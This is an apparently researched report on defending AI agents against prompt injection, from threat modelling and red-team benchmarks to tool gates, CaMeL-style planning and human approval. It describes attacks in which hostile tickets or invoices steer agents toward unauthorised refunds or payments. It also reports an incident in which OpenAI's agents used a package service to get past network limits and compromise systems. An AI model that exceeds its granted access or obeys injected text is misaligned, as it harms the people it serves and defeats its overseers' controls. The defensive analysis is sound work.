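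Sources disagree about whether a team using the old methods will notice new kinds of threats. The OpenClaw study suggests that it can if it draws the trust boundaries in the right places. The email-processing study suggests that it may not, since even methods adapted for AI missed excessive agency. OWASP and Schneider take a middle position. OWASP says that teams must expand established methods such as STRIDE or map them to AI, and Schneider says that STRIDE still works for a system's individual components. The middle position seems right on the present evidence, but nobody has given the same agent system to several teams using different methods and counted the real flaws each team found.

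### Testing a threat model

A team can check part of its threat model by attacking the system. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in November, tests how well automated services do this. It consists of 46 scenarios built in ten open-source agent applications, including a coding assistant, an online shop, a trading agent and a banking assistant. Each scenario has a starting state, a security policy, an objective for the attacker, limits on the attacker's access, and a separate program that determines whether the attack worked.

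The elements of a scenario closely match those of a threat model entry, so the shop could turn its own entries into tests. For the unwanted refund, the policy would be that no refund goes out unless an employee requests it. The simulated attacker could only submit a ticket, and an employee would then ask for a summary. The checking program would look for a payment in the refund system's records, because the agent's reply might falsely report a refund or omit a real one.

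Zhou and colleagues ran four testing services three times on every scenario, for 552 valid runs in all.

| Service | Verified successes in 138 runs | Success rate | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | 35 | 25.4% | 15 of 46 |
| Dreadnode | 35 | 25.4% | 15 of 46 |
| Promptfoo | 35 | 25.4% | 14 of 46 |
| DeepTeam | 29 | 21.0% | 12 of 46 |

Together, the services broke 18 of the 46 scenarios. Four of those were each broken by only one service, in only one of its three runs, so a company that had bought a different service, or run the same one only once, could easily have missed them. No service broke any of the 14 scenarios involving the banking assistant, a smart home or a tool for managing servers.

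These rates are weak evidence about the best current agents, because eight of the applications used GPT-4.1 mini, a small 2025 model, and the other two used Claude Haiku 4.5. The study is more useful for evaluating the testers, and it gives several reasons not to treat a failed attack as proof of safety.

An attack can nearly succeed. In one run, the banking assistant read a hostile invoice, chose the attacker as the payee and asked the user to confirm the payment. The run ended there, and the researchers correctly recorded a failure because no money had moved. A user who confirmed without reading would have paid the attacker.

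Another is that the services made limited attempts. They could send up to ten messages when talking to an agent directly, but could plant hostile content only once per run for the agent to find during its work. The average PyRIT run used at most about two cents' worth of model output at GPT-4.1 mini's prices. A real attacker could spend far more and keep trying.

A few failed attacks are also weak statistical evidence. In one GreyZone scenario, which closely resembles the kitchenware shop's problem, an attacker tries to use invoices or notes to make a merchant's agent issue an unauthorised refund. All 12 attempts failed. Even if the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. When a single service fails three times out of three, the limit is about 63%. Promptfoo failed in all three of its counted runs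 on a scenario about a confidential memo, but it obtained the memo in a separate case study of the same scenario.

Zhou and colleagues therefore take a negative result to mean that a service did not demonstrate the attack under the tested conditions, not that the agent is secure. A success is much more informative, because one verified violation proves that a path exists. Tests also cover only threats that somebody has written down. If the shop built its tests from the web-form diagram, it could pass them all without checking whether a ticket can cause a refund.

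## Can firm boundaries be restored, and at what cost?

A successful test would show the kitchenware shop that a ticket can cause a refund, but not how to prevent it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, argues that designers should assume that somebody will mislead the model. Operating systems take a similar approach to the programs they run, controlling which files and connections each one can use rather than trying to make every program trustworthy. For an agent, software outside the model has to enforce the limits. A hostile ticket may still get the model to request a refund, but the paper doesn't count that as a security violation if the software blocks the request.

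The protection depends on the rules expressing what the shop wants, the software that enforces them working, and every route to a connected system passing through that software. The last condition failed in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During internal training and tests with some safeguards switched off, OpenAI's agents had restricted network access but could fetch software packages through a shared service. Without direction from an outside attacker, they used that service to make other internet requests and went on to compromise systems at both companies.

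### Least privilege and the privilege-drop rule

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. If the shop's agent can only read tickets, no ticket can make it pay a refund. But an agent's task changes with each request. An employee may want a summary in the morning and a refund in the afternoon. If the agent has a permanent credential that covers both, a ticket it reads for the morning summary could make it pay a refund.

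One way to restore firm boundaries is to grant an agent a permission when a task needs it and revoke it immediately afterwards. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists this as an open research problem. The approach works poorly for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day. For riskier uses, the brief also discusses a simpler limit: no agent may have access to private data, read untrusted content and be able to communicate with outsiders all at once. An agent that reads strangers' emails in a private inbox could then write only to approved recipients.

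The rule that David C recommends makes permissions depend on what the agent has read, because the model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text. He doesn't say what should happen when several people wrote it. A cautious version would keep only the actions that all of them may take. If P(*x*) is the set of actions open to party *x*, then after reading a ticket and the delivery notice attached to it, the agent may take only the actions in

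P(employee) ∩ P(customer) ∩ P(courier)

The employee may edit any account and request refunds. The customer may change only her own address, so once the agent has read her ticket, it can change her address but can't pay her or edit another account, as the shop intended. But the courier may not change anything, so after the agent reads the delivery notice, it can no longer update even her address. The shop could avoid this by having a separate model read the notice and return only a delivery date.

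Dropping permissions also doesn't remove text from the context. If the agent has already read staff notes about suspected fraud, it could still repeat them in a reply to the customer. To prevent this, the agent program would have to start a new context before opening the ticket.

### Tool gates

A tool gate offers finer control than a permission because it can examine the details of each call. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a gate that decides on each call separately. In its banking example, the agent must already have checked the balance and must choose the transfer's purpose from a fixed list. The recipient must also appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request, and not only in a document the agent has read. If the call passes, the gate issues a signed token that is valid for one transfer within 30 seconds. The shop could use a similar check to reject any refund whose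 amount doesn't appear in the employee's request.

Suresh and Gao tested the gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office software, with 949 attacked versions. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 45.6% of the time without the gate and 5.1% with it. For GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, the rate fell from 33.2% to zero. The gate also blocked some legitimate work. When there was no attack, GPT-4o completed 3.1 percentage points fewer tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 7.2 points fewer.

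The remaining attacks on GPT-4o got past the gate in three ways. Some aimed only to change what the agent told the user, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others changed a detail that no rule protected, or arrived through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. A shop would have to find gaps of these last two kinds in its own rules. Suresh and Gao wrote their rules before running the tests, but they could see the benchmark's task descriptions, whereas a shop has to write rules for requests its employees haven't made yet. They also didn't test attacks designed to get around the gate.

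Rules can also conflict. In a customer-service example, a program that checks the rules showed that no agent could ever delete a customer, because one rule required a permission that another excluded. A gap in the rules can be worse. Anthropic's Claude Code once asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but it exempted one such command. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, an attacker could use that command to leak a developer's keys.

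### A same-origin rule for agents

For agents that browse the web, Trail of Bits proposes extending the browser's same-origin policy. The agent program would keep a list of the origins, meaning the websites and files, whose content has entered the chat. Each file counts as a separate origin. The number of origins on the list determines where the agent may send requests:

| Origins in the chat | Requests the agent may make | Example |
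|---|---|---|
| None | To any site | The user has typed a question, and the agent has read nothing yet |
| One | Only to that origin | The agent has read a page on the shop's site and may open other pages there |
| Several | None | The agent has also read a courier's page, and either site could have influenced its next request |

Under this rule, a hostile page couldn't make the agent fetch the user's email from another site, because the hostile page would be the only permitted destination. The agent program can apply the rule without judging whether any text is malicious. It needs only an accurate list and control over every tool that can send a request.

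The rule treats each site as one party, which leaves a gap on sites that many people write on. In the attack on an Instagram user, the hostile message and the private messages were all on Instagram. Trail of Bits notes that the stolen text could also leave through Instagram's own chat, and the rule would allow a request to Instagram. The rule also doesn't count the user's own words as an origin, so it wouldn't stop the agent from sending those words to the one site the agent had read.

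Firm boundaries would make agents much less useful. An agent couldn't compare prices at two shops and then place an order in the same chat. Trail of Bits would treat a web search as content from several origins and allow it only when the list is empty. Read strictly, this rule would let the agent search but not open any of the results. The agent would need a new chat to open one, or the user would have to open it.

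Google has built a looser version into Chrome. It describes a "gating function" that selects the sites relevant to each task. The agent can read some of these sites, can read and act on others, and can't see content from the rest of the web. According to SecurityWeek, the function itself isn't exposed to untrusted content. This design allows comparison shopping, but its protection depends on the function selecting the right sites, and a malicious review on a relevant site would still reach the model.

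### Planning before reading

Another approach is to decide what the agent will do before it reads anything an outsider wrote. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs that restrict an agent in this or a related way. They think a general-purpose agent built on current kinds of model is unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees, so each design gives up some tasks to protect others.

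| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, if it is in the user's request | Tasks that depend on a result |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email | Changing course after reading |
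| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified | Details that don't fit the restricted answer |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text but has no tools | Supply a false value | Plans that depend on what the text means |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the isolated reader | Supply false values or alter text that the program passes on | Steps that the model couldn't foresee |
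| Context-minimisation | The agent program deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the first action | Answers that depend on the exact request |

The best-known example of code-then-execute is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. A model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted language similar to Python, and an interpreter runs the program. If the shop's employee asks the agent to update a customer's address from ticket 1730 and summarise the ticket, the program might look like this:

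```
ticket  = read_ticket(1730)
address = isolated_model("Find the new address", ticket)
update_address(ticket.account, address)
summary = isolated_model("Summarise the complaint", ticket)
show(summary)
```

The model that writes the program doesn't receive the ticket. A separate model reads the ticket but can't call tools. Text in the ticket can't add a refund because the program contains no refund call and doesn't change while it runs. The interpreter also records where each value came from and can block calls on that basis, such as a payment whose recipient came from an email. As the Frontier Model Forum explains, these protections don't depend on detecting an attack.

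CaMeL assumes that the employee's request is honest and that somebody has written suitable rules for the interpreter. The isolated model may still return a false address or a misleading summary. If the employee says "do whatever this ticket reasonably asks", the model that writes the program can't complete it, because the steps depend on a ticket it isn't allowed to read.

### What CaMeL, ATrust and AgentVisor cost in completed tasks

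Zhang and Lu (2026), in *ATRUST*, measured how much this matters by running CaMeL and their own system, ATrust, on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 longer tasks in shopping, daily life and software development. AgentDyn's web pages and messages often contain instructions the agent must follow to finish the task. The models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2.5.

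ATrust starts by trusting only the user's request. A small trained model then splits everything the agent reads into pieces, keeps those the task needs and drops the rest. It uses the pieces it has kept to judge later ones. When the researchers had it judge every piece against the original request alone, attacks on GPT-4o mini in AgentDyn succeeded 14.0% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the full system.

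*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also relies on a model, but uses it to check each tool call the agent proposes. This second model checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether details such as the recipient match the request. It receives the request and a short, structured history, but not the outside text. If it rejects the call, it returns a reason, and the agent gets one chance to propose a different call.

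| System | Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the system | Tasks completed with no attack, without and with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 46.7% → 0% | 70.9% → 33.9% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, Kimi K2.5 | 8.3% → 0% | 90.1% → 43.5% |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn, Kimi K2.5 | 11.7% → 0% | 71.7% → 0% |
| ATrust | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 46.7% → 1.2% | 70.9% → 79.1% |
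| ATrust | AgentDojo, Kimi K2.5 | 8.3% → 0.5% | 90.1% → 86.9% |
| ATrust | AgentDyn, Kimi K2.5 | 11.7% → 1.3% | 71.7% → 73.3% |
| AgentVisor | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.1% → 0.7% | 85.0% → 85.0% |
| AgentVisor | AgentDojo, GLM-4.7 | 15.2% → 0.9% | 87.5% → 90.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack in these three tests, but it completed about half as many AgentDojo tasks as the unprotected agent and none of the AgentDyn tasks. Its perfect security on AgentDyn is therefore weak evidence that it can protect a working agent. These figures come from the developers of a competing system, and CaMeL's own team might have configured it better. Still, CaMeL's design makes a large loss likely on AgentDyn, because the tasks require the agent to change its plan based on what it reads.

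ATrust and AgentVisor preserved nearly all of the agents' useful work, and ATrust sometimes increased it, perhaps because it removes clutter along with attacks. But neither gives the kind of guarantee CaMeL does, because a model makes the decision in both. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o mini, attacks succeeded 50.2% of the time without ATrust and 3.6% with it. When attacks were adapted to ATrust's filter, the rate rose to 8.3% for an automated attack and 12.1% for one the researchers wrote by hand.

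ATrust also relies on the assumption that hostile instructions are irrelevant to the user's task. This often holds in a benchmark, where an attacker might interrupt a hotel booking to steal a password, but is less likely to hold in the shop, where a refund demand is highly relevant to a complaint about a broken kettle.

AgentVisor reduced the attack success rate to 0.65%, with an average loss of 1.45% in completed tasks. The low success rate overstates how much AgentVisor helps, because six of the seven styles of indirect attack succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-4o with no defence. The seventh, shown in the table, was much more effective. AgentVisor made ordinary tasks take about 1.4 times as long, and tasks under attack up to 2.3 times as long. AgentVisor doesn't check the agent's second proposal, so it relies on the agent to follow the correction. Blocking the first proposal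 outright would be stricter, but when Ying and colleagues tried that, the agent completed only 13.3% of users' tasks under indirect attack, compared with 66.7% when it could correct itself.

A defence can also cause harm by removing too much. In an example from Zhang and Lu, a user asks an agent to transfer the money in an account to a friend, but leave enough for the electricity bill. A filter called PIGuard detects an attack on the electricity company's page and removes the whole page, including the form the agent needs to get the bill. The agent guesses that the bill is $100 and transfers $1,710. The attack fails, but the real bill is $156.90, so the user can't pay it.

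### Why strict tracking blocks open-ended work

CaMeL and similar systems use information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and carries them along as the data moves. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, define a label as a pair (*R*, *t*), in which *R* is the set of people who may read the data and *t* is how far the system trusts it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result may go only to people who could read both, and gets the lower of the two trust levels:

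(*R*, *t*) ∧ (*R*′, *t*′) = (*R* ∩ *R*′, min(*t*, *t*′))

Suppose the shop's agent reads a trusted fraud note that only staff may see, then an untrusted ticket that both staff and the customer may see. The combined label is "staff only, untrusted", so the agent can no longer write to the customer or take any action that requires trusted input. Reading more can't lift these restrictions, because each new label either leaves the combined one unchanged or makes it stricter.

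A conventional program could keep the fraud note and the ticket in separate variables, each with its own label. A language model processes its whole context together, so under cautious tracking, every output eventually carries the restrictions on every input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion and describes it as unsolved. Estimating which inputs influenced an output would help, but attempts to trace an action to its sources still give only probabilities.

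The usual solution is a controlled exception, where an authorised person or program is allowed to release a particular secret or treat a particular untrusted value as trusted for one purpose. Kravchenko and colleagues built a system that looks for such exceptions whenever it blocks a call. It can also have a temporary copy of the agent read the untrusted text and return only one of a few permitted answers. The main agent never sees the text, so its label doesn't change. Across 1,320 protected test runs, they observed no successful attack, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks.

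The researchers point out that the temporary agent can still return the wrong answer. If it can answer only "damaged" or "not damaged", a hostile ticket can't pass an instruction through it, but can still make it report that an undamaged kettle is damaged.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

A gate that judges each call separately can approve every step of a harmful sequence, as in the 5G network example. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues also give a hospital example in which nobody has attacked the agent. It brings forward several patients' discharges for good reasons, each acceptable on its own, but together they break a rule about how long the hospital must observe its patients.

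They propose trajectory-level assurance, which checks the whole sequence of actions and the resulting system state against the organisation's rules. Before approving a discharge, the check would cover earlier discharges as well as the patient in question. In the shop, it would compare a new refund with everything already paid to that customer.

Simple versions of this already exist. Suresh and Gao's gate can require one action before another, limit how often an agent uses a permission, and prevent it from holding two dangerous permissions at once. It also keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 and drops by 30% after each suspicious event, to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. After the second event, the gate by default removes the agent's permission to change anything, and after the third it isolates the agent. This limits repeated attempts, but three hostile tickets could also put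 the shop's agent out of service.

According to Lotfi and colleagues, no deployed system connects an agent's tool calls to the standards its organisation has to follow. Some monitors enforce rules about sequences of actions, but people have to write those rules by hand. Programs that use a language model to turn written standards into formal rules can't guarantee that the rules are complete or faithful to the standards. Monitoring also usually covers one agent at a time, so two agents with a $500 daily limit each could pay out $1,000 when the shop meant $500 in total. The paper sets out a research agenda but doesn't test a solution, so it gives no evidence of how much legitimate work such a system would block.

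### Human approval

If an employee has to confirm a refund on a separate screen, text in the ticket can't approve it for her. She knows whether she asked for the refund, and the decision takes a few seconds.

Approval works much less well when requests are frequent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users of its coding agent tire of approving commands and stop paying close attention. They approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe.

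A test by Anthropic is stronger evidence. Hyrax, a site for software developers, reports that people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and that their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline. Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, and the test used technical commands, which are harder to judge than a refund. Still, it shows that a company shouldn't rely on approval from an employee who has already reviewed dozens of requests.

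Long requests cause a similar problem. Trail of Bits considered showing users the exact text sent to the model, but expects them to accept long documents without reading them, which it calls "security theater". It thinks such reviews can work for short content, or when software highlights suspicious passages.

It may help to ask people for approval less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, according to Hyrax, so they evidently read plans more carefully than single commands. But they may mostly be rejecting poor plans rather than dangerous ones. Each approval should apply only to the exact call shown. Otherwise an employee could approve a $20 refund and the agent could pay a different amount or a different customer.

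### Correct permission, false facts

None of these methods can verify that a customer is telling the truth. Suppose the employee tells the agent to refund anyone whose kettle arrived broken. A customer with an undamaged kettle writes that it is broken, and the agent pays her. The employee authorised the refund, the amount is within the limit, and the ticket contains no hidden instruction. Similarly, the tool gate in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* blocked every invalid proof but let through a false claim once the attacker controlled enough signers.

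Shops faced this kind of fraud long before they had agents. They can still ask for a photograph, require the customer to return the item and limit refunds per account. An agent makes the problem worse mainly by acting faster and asking fewer questions. The designer therefore has to decide which claims the agent may accept from a stranger without checking, as well as which actions it may take.

### Better systems or better models?

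*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a model's own resistance to attack can never be the only boundary. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues defeated most of the twelve defences they attacked, which supports this conjecture. Engineers can also read, analyse and tighten a fixed rule without retesting the whole model.

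The opposing argument is that training now prevents most attacks with little loss of useful work, while firm external limits cause a large loss. GPT-6 Astra's high resistance rates support the first claim, and CaMeL's results on AgentDyn support the second. Better models also stop attacks that a gate misses. Behind the same gate with the same rules, attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time against GPT-4o but never against GPT-5.4. Only the model's own resistance, or another model's, can protect output such as a summary, because no fixed rule can determine whether a summary is fair.

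The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the position paper accepts that better models leave less for other defences to do. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that fixed controls alone may not balance security and usefulness well, and recommends adding classifiers. The remaining dispute is over how much harm a designer may leave for the model alone to prevent. In the shop, a misleading summary is probably tolerable because an employee can check it against the ticket. Refunds need a fixed limit even if the model almost never fails, because an unlimited refund would not be tolerable.

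Current products already combine the two. Chrome restricts which sites its agent can use and adds a second model that compares each proposed action with the user's goal. This model receives only a description of the action and can veto it. Google Cloud says CaMeL partly inspired the model. Unlike CaMeL's interpreter, however, the model makes a judgement and can be wrong.

Claude Code combines permission rules, a classifier that reviews actions, and an optional sandbox. In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier's review the default for most individual and team plans, though large companies have to switch it on. Anthropic calls the sandbox safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure it for each new capability. A developer who leaves the sandbox off depends on the permission rules and a classifier that missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's test.
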